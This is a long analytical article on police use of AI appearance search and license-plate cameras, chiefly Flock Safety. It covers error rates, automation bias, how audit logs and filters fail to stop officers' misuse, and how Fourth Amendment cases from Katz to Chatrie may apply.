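In other cases the technology itself failed. Police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch in 2024 because a Flock camera had misread his plate as that of a suspected stolen vehicle. An officer set a police dog on him. The bites left him unable to work as a forklift driver, and he lost his job and then his home.

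Flock says its accuracy is in the high 90s. A 2021 test by the research firm IPVM, which Flock disputes, found an error rate of 10%, and a Flock representative told an Iowa city council in 2025 that accuracy was about 90%. None of these figures applies to searches for clothing.

### What a human check can catch

Supporters reply that the software only suggests matches and that a person decides whether to act on them. The Princeton researchers also want a human to review the output of any such system. A careful reviewer can remove many errors. Suppose a detective rejects 90% of the wrong results in the earlier illustration and keeps 90% of the right ones. The five-camera search would then have about 1.6 right results and 0.04 wrong ones, but the citywide search would still have about eight right results and 200 wrong ones.

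The assumed 90% may be too generous. The software has already discarded the people who look least like the suspect, so the reviewer sees mostly lookalikes. A coat or bag that caused a false match may mislead the reviewer too. At ten seconds each, checking 2,000 results would take more than five and a half hours, and the reviewer's attention is likely to fade long before the end.

People also tend to trust a computer's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias. The Innocence Project summarizes decades of controlled studies in aviation, medicine and military command that found people did this even when the computer was clearly wrong. The studies cover two kinds of error: errors of omission, when people miss something because the computer did not point it out, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation.

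In a 2004 mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, reviewers detected 68% of cancers without help, but only 52% when a computer aid failed to mark them correctly. Similarly, a detective who relies on a list of results may pay less attention to someone the software left out. The study doesn't show how often reviewers accept a wrong match, because it measured missed cancers, which are the opposite mistake.

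False matches have led to wrongful stops. In 2009, San Francisco police stopped Denise Green at gunpoint after a license plate reader misread a 3 on her plate as a 7. Department policy required officers to compare her plate with the one in the alert, but none did until about 20 minutes after detaining her.

In Colorado, officers ordered Brittany Gilliam and her family out of an SUV at gunpoint and handcuffed them, including her daughter and nieces, over an alert for a motorcycle with Montana plates. These cases show that having a human in the process doesn't guarantee that anyone checks an alert against the vehicle before acting on it. We can't use them to estimate how often officers skip that check, because a stop avoided by checking would rarely make the news.

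Careful review may not be enough either. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, discuss studies in which AI-drafted reports could introduce errors even when officers reviewed them. An officer who attended the incident can at least compare the draft with memory, but a detective looking at two blurry figures in dark coats often has no independent knowledge to check the match against.

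None of this research tested how detectives judge matches between people in surveillance video. Researchers could test this by showing detectives pairs of images already known to show either the same person or two different people. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the detectives that software had suggested each match, tell the other half nothing about where the matches came from, and compare how often each group accepted a pair that showed different people.

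## Whether logs and filters prevent misuse

Vendors and police usually respond to concerns about misuse by citing filters, which check a query before the search runs, and audit logs, which record who searched for what and why. Most of the public evidence on both controls comes from Flock Safety's police customers, because public-records laws have forced many of them to release their logs.

### Police searches for people

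The queries in 404 Media's July 2026 review mostly read like a witness's description. Besides the skateboarder and the heavy-set man in the hat, they include a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* gives more examples from the review, including "male with tattoos" and a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair". A witness may have described the woman that way, so a query that names race isn't proof of misuse. To tell whether the search was proper, we would need to know what the officer was investigating.

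404 Media's article includes screenshots from Have I Been Flocked, a website where the campaigner Cris van Pelt publishes police search logs. When officers search another agency's cameras, the search also appears in that agency's log, so one town's records can reveal searches by police in other states. The Next Web reports that the site's organizers requested logs from more than 6,500 agencies, and that the data they collected is incomplete and often redacted. The "at least hundreds" of searches for people are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside Flock seems to know the total.

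### What the filters stop

FreeForm, Flock's description search, uses an AI moderation system that can allow a query, warn the user or block the search. In *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, a post on the company's website, Thomas (2026) writes that slurs, sexual innuendo and people's names return no results. A query that may involve free speech, religion or assembly brings up a warning. If the user continues, the system sends the search to a superior for review.

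A log from Dunwoody, Georgia, shows how the system treated particular queries. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* describes 606 searches that an account called "Flock Intelligence" ran on the city's cameras between August and December 2025. Most of the searches used FreeForm, and most of the published examples concern a vehicle's appearance.

| Query | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
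| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Vehicle | Warning, then the search ran |
| "a car with a british flag" | Vehicle | Warning, then the search ran |
| "car with two occupants" | Vehicle | Blocked |
| "crazy looking car" | Vehicle | Blocked |
| "yellow backpack" | Person | Allowed |
| "person on scooter" | Person | Allowed |

The account does not belong to a police agency. Van Pelt suspects that someone used it to follow particular vehicles, but Flock says it tests its products in Dunwoody with the city's permission. Many of the queries look like tests. The queries show how the filter behaved in late 2025, regardless of who typed them.

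Thomas writes that a search for "Japanese flag" should return nothing, yet a search for a British flag went ahead after a warning. Flock may have tightened its rules since that search, or the filter may be inconsistent. A warning makes sense when police search for a bumper sticker, since a witness may have seen one on a getaway car, but it protects nobody unless a superior reviews the search.

In September 2026, WIRED reconstructed Flock's search interface from code sent to officers' browsers, according to AInauten. TechRadar reports that the interface blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. Officers must also accept a notice that begins "You are responsible for your searches". Flock denies that anyone can search by race, but the logs contain the query for a white woman. The block may be newer than that query, or the filter may have treated "white" as a color. Blocking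 the word entirely would also prevent searches for white shirts.

Other search terms do not refer to any trait on a list of protected traits. Van Pelt reports in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation* that the moderation system approved "tweaker on a bike", which uses a slang word for a methamphetamine user.

A skilled user can tamper with the filter if it runs in the browser, but not if it runs on Flock's servers. The Dunwoody log records the filter's decision on many queries, which suggests that the servers either make the decision or at least receive it, but the browser code isn't enough to show which.

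WIRED also found an "AI-powered watch list", which turns a description search into a live alert. An officer marks part of a city and enters a description, such as "person wearing scrubs". The software then monitors the video cameras in that area until someone matches the description.

Any filter that checks only words will miss some misuse, because the same description can serve different purposes. Police might search for people in scrubs near a hospital to find a thief who stole a uniform, or near an abortion clinic to find out who works there. To tell these searches apart, someone has to look at the marked area and the officer's reason for choosing it.

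### Officers who tracked partners

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an officer using appearance search to stalk someone. The known cases involve license plates. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Within about a week of publication, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases.

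The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times. His misuse came to light when he admitted in a text message that he had used a Flock camera, though he said he had done it only once. Months later, Bakely looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked and learned how often he had searched. A judge found the chief's conduct "concerning" but refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence of current stalking. State agents later arrested him, and he died before trial.

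Victims also uncovered a case in Milwaukee, by looking up their plates on the same website. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports that an officer there allegedly tracked a partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. The department then withdrew most officers' access to Flock. Van Pelt's *Sunlight for the Surveillers* reports that residents of Joplin, Missouri, found suspicious patterns in published logs that 14 months of police oversight had missed.

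Colleagues and supervisors have caught some officers misusing searches. In Orange City, Florida, an officer searched for his ex-girlfriend's license plate at least 69 times and her parents' plates at least 39 times. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports that a colleague noticed him searching while they sat in their patrol cars. In Savannah, Georgia, the police department fired six employees, four of them officers, for searching for friends and family and letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. The department told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that Flock's audit tool had alerted it.

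An officer can make an improper search look routine by entering a false reason. In Menasha, Wisconsin, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to a clinic to seek an abortion. According to the criminal complaint, he labeled his searches for her vehicle as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

### Searches on the job

Other disputed searches were part of an officer's work, so whether they count as misuse depends on the law and on what the city that owned the cameras had agreed to. The Texas sheriff's office that looked for a woman after a self-administered abortion ran a license plate search across more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. Reporters found the search because the officer had typed "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason.

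Reporters also uncovered the immigration searches through local plate logs, where they found thousands of entries containing words such as "ICE" and "deportee." Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, says in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that some of the searches reached cameras in states whose laws forbid that use.

City officials in Mountain View, California, discovered that outside agencies had searched the city's license plate data without permission. Freiberger's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results* reports that more than 250 agencies ran an estimated 600,000 of these searches. The city shut down all 30 of its cameras in February 2026. The number of agencies suggests a fault in how the city's data was shared, which is a different problem from one officer lying about a search. Atstupenas notes that some platforms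 share data broadly by default, and mentions a police chief who did not know that the department had joined nationwide search.

Among these cases, Flock's advice on watching protests comes closest to appearance search. beSpacific's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026) summarizes a 404 Media report on a webinar in which a Flock manager explained how crime centers could monitor "established events" such as parades, bike races and the No Kings protests. The software combines plate readers with drones and other cameras, some of which can show people on foot. The webinar is evidence of training, but it doesn't prove that any agency watched a protest this way or searched the video by appearance. Journalists found the webinar among the company's materials, and an audit log would not have revealed it.

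Flock's staff have also faced accusations over live video from a Jewish community center in Dunwoody. Thomas replies that an employee viewed the camera only once, during a demonstration the city had authorized, and that the company now teaches staff to use places such as retail parking lots for demonstrations. The dispute is about watching live video, not searching by plate or appearance.

### The argument over audit logs

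The ACLU argues that logs are a weak check because they rely on officers to report their own purpose. EFF examined 11.4 million nationwide license plate searches from a six-month period and found that for over 14% of them, about 1.6 million, the only reason entered was "investigation", which is too vague to help an auditor. The ACLU says that requiring a case number has the same weakness, because an officer can enter a false one. Civil-rights lawyers told the ACLU that police sometimes file body-camera footage under the wrong number so that nobody can find it.

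Publicity may also lead officers to write less about why they ran a search. If the Texas officer had left out the word "abortion", reporters would probably never have found the search. A Houston-area police intelligence center later told officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. The center warned that people might use the published logs to retaliate against police. When EFF asked Sacramento's police about six searches that contained a slur for Romani people, the department said it had reminded staff to be careful how they document their reasons. Such reminders may improve the language in the logs without changing what police search for.

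An officer can also get past a filter that relies on a stated reason by giving a false one. Flock Safety (2025) advertised search filters as a safeguard against plate searches that a law or an agency's policy forbids. But ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that officers could get past an earlier version by typing "investigation" or "hehehe". Flock later replaced the text box with a menu, but an officer can still pick a false reason from it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon negotiated such filters for his state's data and later called the agreement "meaningless".

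Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replies that the logs exposed the abuse. "It’s that Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, said about 40 officers had been disciplined, charged or fired who otherwise would not have been. The argument has some merit, because an officer who parks outside a former partner's house may leave no record, while the Braselton chief left hundreds.

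The ACLU also wants to keep the logs, so the two sides differ mainly on whether logs are enough. In Braselton, Milwaukee and Joplin, police supervisors did not find the evidence of misuse in the logs, but victims or other residents did after the records became public. Savannah's case shows that an internal check can work when a department uses one. Atstupenas argues that a log deters officers only if they know somebody reads it.

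The person who reviews the logs also has to be trustworthy. In Milwaukee, an internal-affairs detective who was investigating another officer's misuse of Flock now faces charges himself. Prosecutors say a separate investigation found that he had used Flock to watch someone and that he later admitted putting a GPS tracker on the person's car.

Public access to the logs is in dispute. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that Flock sharply reduced the information in them and pressured the companies that host van Pelt's site, saying the site endangered officers and the public. The ACLU and EFF want laws to keep plate records private, because an unredacted log also exposes the people police looked up. Van Pelt's *Who Watches the Watchers?* objects that such a law would have prevented the discovery in Milwaukee. Both concerns are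 reasonable. An independent auditor with access to the full records could protect the plates, but victims would then depend on the auditor to find what they can now look up themselves.

Auditors also need a log whose records don't change. Van Pelt claims in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* that 3% to 7% of the records changed daily between downloads, including times and search ID numbers. Flock describes its log as permanent. An outside expert could check whether records change by downloading the same month's log on several days and comparing the copies.

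### Why appearance searches are harder to audit

Much of this also applies to appearance search, since the same officers use both tools and can lie about their reasons in either. But people can find searches about themselves more easily in a plate log than in a log of descriptions. Bakely could look up her plate because it was the same in all the searches. If the officers had searched for "woman in green coat" instead, she could not have known which of those searches were about her.

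The same difference makes automatic checks harder. Flock's Audit Assistance tool checks for signs of misuse, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. An officer who stalked someone by appearance might type "green coat" on Monday and "blonde ponytail" on Tuesday, and software that counts repeated terms would not connect the two searches. To review a search by example, an auditor would need the picture the officer used.

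Repeated searches of the cameras around one house, gym or school could reveal an officer's misuse, whatever words the officer enters. Checking for this pattern would require a log of which cameras each search covered and which results the officer opened. Van Pelt writes that a column giving the number of devices searched disappeared from Flock's logs in February 2026. That column would have shown only how many cameras were searched, not where they were.

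### Flock's changes of August 2026

On August 13, about a week after the Post's investigation, Flock announced that several optional safeguards would become mandatory. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) describes the changes, most of which leave an important decision to the customer.

| Change | What it leaves to police or local government |
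|---|---|
| Default retention of plate data falls from 30 days to seven | Existing customers keep their current periods, and any agency can choose a longer one |
| Evidence Mode preserves data for an active case | Detectives choose what to preserve |
| Cities can limit outside searches to certain offenses | The city must set the limits, and the searching officer must state the offense honestly |
| All police customers must use Audit Assistance by the end of 2026 | The agency's administrator reviews what the tool flags |
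| The system locks out users whose searches look abnormal | The administrator decides whether to restore access |
| Every police search needs a case code by the end of 2026 | Officers can bypass this in an emergency, and the administrator reviews it afterwards |

The new system therefore depends on the administrator, who in some towns is the police chief. A chief who stalks someone could be the person who reviews the alert. Langley told the Post he hoped mayors and city managers would press for regular audits or for supervision by an outside agency.

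Making the tools mandatory should still help, because only about a third of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance by August. The tool can flag an officer who looks up the same plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious. Officers who lie about their searches would therefore have to be more careful. But Flock won't disclose the tool's criteria, saying this would help officers avoid detection. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism" until there is evidence that the tool works. He also argues that the law should require such safeguards, so that they don't depend on one company.

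Langley writes that police run over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week, so most investigations would lose little from the shorter retention period. However, the shorter period does little to prevent stalking. The Braselton chief sometimes searched dozens of times a week, and he needed only the latest records to know where Bakely was that day. The ACLU says the shorter period could be "a step in the right direction" but wants 48 hours. It also warns that Evidence Mode could preserve a great deal of data about people who are not suspects if it keeps everything a search returns.

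The new retention period covers plate-reader data, and the announcement sets none for video. The case-code rule applies to all police searches. According to The Next Web, Flock designed these controls for searches a person starts, so they may not catch leads that its OS Investigate tool generates.

### What a misuse rate would need

Ulevitch called the number of known cases, 46, "infinitesimally small". That would be about one in 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users, but the figure compares officers caught over several years with current users. The ACLU points out that nobody knows whether Flock and its auditing tools catch 95% of violators or 5%. The 46 cases would imply about 48 violators at the higher rate and 920, or about one user in 150, at the lower.

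A sound estimate of misuse would have to include searches that nobody has complained about. Auditors from outside the department could draw a random sample of all searches from a given period, compare each one with the case file, and ask the officer to explain any that didn't match. The rate would be the share of sampled searches that were improper. To get a rate per officer, they would instead sample officers and check each one's searches over the same period.

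Such a sample must be large to rule out a serious problem. Suppose auditors checked 1,000 random searches and found nothing improper. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

Among the 11.4 million searches that EFF examined, that would allow for as many as 34,000 improper ones.

The auditors would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as improper. An officer who tracks a former partner breaks the rules almost everywhere, but an immigration search may be lawful for the agency that runs it and forbidden by the city whose cameras it uses. The auditors should report separate rates for these two kinds of search, because a stricter audit might reduce personal misuse, while only a change in sharing rules would reduce the immigration searches.

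Nobody has published even the total number of appearance searches for people in a given period, which is needed to calculate a rate of misuse. Flock could supply that total from its own logs, along with how many searches its filter blocked, how many continued after a warning, and how many of the warned searches a supervisor reviewed.

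## Whether American police need a warrant

So far, courts have mostly let American police query recordings of public places without a warrant. No published decision seems to address a query for a person by clothing or build. The closest decisions concern vehicles, and they are somewhat hard to reconcile with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which held that obtaining just two hours of phone location data was a search.

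The Fourth Amendment limits a police query of surveillance video only if the query counts as a "search" in the legal sense. An officer can query a million images without carrying out such a search. If the query is a search, police normally need a warrant, though emergencies are an exception. A judge may issue a warrant only if police show probable cause to expect evidence and describe what they want to examine.

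### The telephone booth, the beeper and the phone

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded a man placing bets. Earlier cases had asked whether officers physically intruded on someone's property. The Court held that the eavesdropping was a search even though nobody entered the booth. Courts still use the test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society regard that expectation as reasonable. The Court also wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, which seems to include a red shirt worn on a sidewalk.

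Supporters of video search rely on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which officers used a tracking beeper to follow one car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The defendant warned that a ruling for the police would let them watch any citizen around the clock. Opponents rely on the Court's answer that different principles might apply if "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, though the Court did not define a dragnet.

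In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. The Court held that this was a search because the agents had physically intruded on the car. That reasoning does not protect people filmed by a camera on a pole. But five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking a car for so long invaded the driver's privacy, even on public roads.

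In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court adopted that view, holding by five votes to four that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Without a warrant, police investigating a string of robberies had obtained from wireless carriers 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone, an average of 101 a day. The Court stressed that such records were cheap to use, covered past movements and were kept on everyone, not only suspects. An index of city video has the same three features.

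However, the majority called its decision narrow and wrote that it was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". Police can cite that sentence to defend nearly any street camera. The justices did not consider whether a camera is still conventional once software has indexed everyone it records.

### Planes over Baltimore and cameras on poles

*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) is the appeals-court case closest to citywide video search. A contractor's planes recorded about 90% of Baltimore for about 12 hours a day, and the police program kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, so analysts could not search by clothing, such as a red shirt. Instead, they followed a dot through the images and used other evidence to identify the person.

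The full Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and other states, held 8–7 that police conducted a search when they accessed these images. The planes did not fly at night, so each person's trail had gaps, but the majority thought police could still deduce people's habits from 45 days of daytime movements. It added that people understand security cameras on city streets may film them.

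Appearance search uses much sharper images than the planes took, but street cameras leave much larger gaps in coverage. As re-identification gets better at linking sightings across those gaps, a network of ordinary cameras becomes more like the planes.

*United States v. Tuggle* (2021) favors the police. Federal agents had put three cameras on poles near Travis Tuggle's home in Illinois and recorded its exterior for about 18 months without a warrant. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search. It reasoned that any passer-by could have seen what the cameras recorded, and that the cameras did not capture all of Tuggle's movements because they could not follow him down the road. The judges were still uneasy about how long the recording had lasted.

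Other courts have disagreed about pole cameras. In 2021 the Colorado Supreme Court held that three months of recording by a camera that could see over a fence was a search. The next year, six judges of the First Circuit split evenly on whether eight months of recording outside a home in Massachusetts was a search, though all six agreed that prosecutors could use the evidence.

*Tuggle* strongly supports letting police keep one camera on one place for a long time without a warrant. Its support for following a man in a red shirt through 50 linked cameras is weaker, because the judges relied on the fact that Tuggle's cameras could not do that.

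### A Camaro with a bumper sticker

The ruling that comes closest to addressing appearance search is *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. In December 2021 a man robbed or tried to rob ten stores around Cleveland. Security video showed a black Chevrolet Camaro with a temporary plate in the rear window and a black-and-white sticker on the bumper, but investigators could not read the plate.

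An intelligence specialist from the federal firearms agency then searched two plate-reader networks by description, using terms such as "Chevrolet Black All Images" and "Black No Plates". One result showed a Camaro with a matching sticker and a legible plate. The car belonged to Lawrence Sturdivant, who was on parole for robbery. The case file eventually contained 26 plate-reader photographs of the car, taken over six weeks.

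Judge J. Philip Calabrese refused to exclude the evidence. He held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a license plate or the outside of a car. He also found that the photographs revealed little about Sturdivant's life. All were taken between 6:30 a.m. and 5:30 p.m., and none linked the car to a particular home.

But he called the question "close and difficult". Investigators had time to get a warrant and apparently had probable cause, so he thought getting one would have been the best practice. He warned that evidence from such databases was "at risk in the absence of a warrant". The specialist seems to have run 80 to 90 queries on one of the networks in three days. Because investigators did not save the results, the court could not tell how many other images the system had returned.

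This was an entity-type search, so the ruling covers the method as well as the technology. Part of its reasoning also applies to searches for people, since anyone on the street can see a coat just as they can see a bumper sticker. But Judge Calabrese also relied on earlier decisions that drivers should expect little privacy because governments regulate cars heavily and require visible plates. That reasoning applies less well to pedestrians, since no law requires them to wear anything that identifies them. *Sturdivant* is a trial-court decision, so other judges are free to reject it.

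### 176 cameras in Norfolk

Most courts have reached the same result for plate readers. The most detailed recent decision is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. With help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, drivers Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued over the city's 176 Flock cameras. Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city without a trial on January 27, 2026.

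Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed one driver's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. The system kept the images for 21 days, the limit under a new Virginia law, and officers could search them by license plate, vehicle appearance or both.

The City of Norfolk (2026) argued that the drivers had no right to challenge queries of their plates and that its use of the cameras was not a search. Judge Davis accepted the first argument because police had never looked up either car except in connection with the lawsuit. The drivers could therefore challenge only the recording and storage of the images. This rule could be a serious obstacle to lawsuits over appearance search, because people who cannot find themselves in a log of descriptions would struggle to prove that a query had returned their picture.

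Judge Davis also concluded that even if police did query the database, they could not use it to reconstruct the whole of anyone's movements. The cameras stood in 75 clusters along Norfolk's roughly 1,700 miles of road, or one cluster for every 23 miles. The system matched each driver's full plate two or three times a day on average, compared with 101 location points a day in Carpenter. On days with more than one match, the matches averaged 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart. Both cars were among the 5% that the cameras captured most often, so the system recorded even less about nearly everyone else.

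He compared the cameras' view to looking at the Baltimore images through a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it. He thought the cameras recorded places, as security cameras do, rather than following people.

The drivers had argued in a filing by the Institute for Justice (2025) that gaps should not matter, because phone records and aerial images have gaps too, and police can still work out someone's routine from an incomplete record. Judge Davis accepted that the cameras could help police reconstruct a particular route or link a car to a particular church. But the more police have to add by other means, such as tailing a suspect or collecting doorbell video, the weaker the claim that the cameras themselves capture the whole of a person's movements.

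That reasoning may not apply to appearance search. If street and doorbell cameras feed the same index, and the software proposes the links between them, filling the gaps becomes part of what the technology does rather than separate police work.

Judge Davis limited his ruling to the system in front of him. He wrote that surveillance by plate reader could become unconstitutional at some point, but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". He agreed with other judges that as the cameras grow in number and capability, "the constitutional balancing could conceivably tip the other way". In a footnote, he suggested that a system with cameras on one corner after another might raise the concerns the five justices had in *Jones*.

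Some video networks are much closer to that description. Norfolk's 176 cameras are spread over 66 square miles, or 2.7 per square mile. Chicago's police have access to more than 32,000 cameras in a city of about 234 square miles, or 137 per square mile, roughly 50 times Norfolk's density.

Camera density is not enough, however, because clothing links sightings less reliably than a license plate does. If each link has a 90% chance of being right, as assumed earlier for a short trail, a route of ten sightings has about a 39% chance of being entirely right (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). A court applying Judge Davis's approach to video would therefore need evidence about how many cameras the city has and how well the software works on them.

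The drivers announced on the day of the ruling that they would appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader* (2026). The case is now No. 26-1227 in the Fourth Circuit, which also decided the Baltimore case. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) summarizes a brief dated April 20, in which the ACLU and EFF argue that plate readers violate drivers' expectations of privacy because police can use the data to deduce the movements of people they never suspected. The Innocence Project's brief on mistaken stops, available from NYU School of Law (2026), has the same date. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

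### Two hours of phone location

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* on June 29, 2026, while that appeal was under way. The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had security video but no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones that had been near the scene.

Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-meter radius. They then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

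The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected this. She wrote that even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer, and that police could choose the two hours of a political rally. In her view, the Amendment also sets no minimum amount for a search, so an officer who opens a front door just far enough to see a rug has still searched the house. She added that taking only a small selection does little to limit the government's power when police can choose it with hindsight from "an all-encompassing database".

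The vote was six to three, with five justices forming a majority without Justice Gorsuch. He agreed with the result, but reasoned that the location records were Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects". That theory offers little to a pedestrian, who does not own the city's video.

Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Alito thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy because the data covered a short time, centered on a public place and came from a service Chatrie had chosen to turn on.

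The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held it invalid at the second and third steps, because officers, rather than a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. A warrant for video could have the same defect. For example, a judge might approve a query for red shirts near a robbery, and a detective might then pick five of the 25 results to follow across the city without the judge's approval.

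Even if Chatrie wins on the warrant, the outcome of his own case may not change. The trial judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The UNC School of Government expects this good-faith exception to apply again.

### Whether the decision reaches cameras

The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in location tracking* reports that some legal scholars and opponents of plate readers expect the ruling to affect these cameras. Searching linked cameras resembles what police did with Google's data, because a detective chooses a place and a time, gets everyone who was there, and follows a few of them further. Justice Kagan's point about Google's database also applies to a street with indexed cameras. She wrote that with such a database, any place that later interests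 police, including a protest march, has "effectively been surveilled" all along.

In *Chatrie*, the Court held that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* contends that the decision defeats a common defense of Flock, that the system collects everything but police look at only a little. The decision also weakens the part of *Sturdivant* in which Judge Calabrese gave weight to how little the 26 photographs had revealed and to the difference between potential and actual invasions of privacy.

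Supporters of the cameras can reasonably respond that the size of the selection stops mattering only after a court finds that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records. The justices found one in phone data largely because a phone goes indoors with its owner, and Location History could show which floor of a building someone was on. They distinguished *Knotts* partly because that beeper case concerned only public roads. The majority did not withdraw what the Court wrote about security cameras in *Carpenter*.

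Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie decision actually means for ALPR technology* makes a similar argument. The company has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the case was not about plate readers and that the phone data included movements inside homes.

Two further differences between phones and cameras help the police's case less than they may seem to. First, the government runs many of the cameras itself, whereas it had to demand the phone data from a company. But the Fourth Circuit held that looking at Baltimore's aerial images was a search even though the city's police had commissioned them. Second, any single camera image shows only what passers-by see, but a query that joins images from many cameras shows more than that.

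Private cameras raise another problem. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court refused to apply this doctrine to Location History, even though users had turned the service on, and a pedestrian who passes a shop's camera has made even less of a choice. But the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not the shopkeeper, who may film the sidewalk and offer the recording to police. A ruling against a police archive might therefore not cover a recording that a shopkeeper hands over.

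Michael Benza, a law professor, takes a middle position in Case Western Reserve University's *Are Flock cameras next* (2026). He thinks plate readers are probably constitutional when police use them narrowly, but he raises greater concerns about tracking people broadly. Many judges may find this position attractive because it would allow the ten-minute check of one corner and restrict the month-long trail. It is harder to reconcile with *Chatrie*, in which the Court declined to draw a line between a short look and a long one. A court could still draw such a line for video by holding that one corner's recording is ordinary security footage and that police create the protected record only when they join many cameras together.

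On balance, *Chatrie* strengthens the case against dense, linked networks much more than the case against a few fixed cameras. Opponents in Norfolk must still persuade the Fourth Circuit that 75 clusters amount to the kind of database the justices had in mind.

### When the search begins

In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, published in 2025 before *Chatrie*, Ferguson argues that video analytics in a citywide crime center is a search. In his view, the older cases on public places do not settle the matter because they concerned people who watched, listened or followed. Analytics software instead separates every object from its background and compares it with patterns learned from earlier images. He considers this an active process of searching, unlike an officer glancing at a screen. He also argues that the Supreme Court's concern about long-term digital tracking in *Jones* and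 *Carpenter* should lead courts to treat such systems as searches.

One objection to the first step is that it confuses two meanings of "search". Software that labels a shirt red gives police nothing that wasn't already in a picture they lawfully took. In *United States v. Ellison* (2006), the Sixth Circuit held that an officer who typed a visible license plate number into a police database had not conducted a search, because the computer only let the officer get available information faster. Ferguson's argument therefore depends mainly on the second step, where speed matters because it makes a new kind of surveillance possible. That step is stronger for a network like Chicago's than for a town with a dozen cameras.

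Ferguson's theory would also be hard to put into practice. If labeling people as the video arrives is itself the search, police would need probable cause before they indexed a street, and they can't have it for everyone who will walk past. A court that adopted the theory would in effect ban indexing in advance. Some opponents would welcome that, but judges might hesitate to go so far, especially since *Carpenter* exempts security cameras. Ferguson would prefer that legislatures settle many of these questions.

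AEI's *Flock camera systems may face a constitutional reckoning* reaches a similar conclusion from the words of the Kansas constitution and the Fourth Amendment. Kansas requires drivers to display plates, and the cameras turn each plate into a record of who was where. The article calls this an ongoing search for everyone's location and compares it to police stopping every driver to copy down a license. That comparison does not apply to pedestrians because it depends on the legal duty to display a plate. The point about analysis turning images into records may still apply to them, since software also turns a pedestrian's picture into an embedding.

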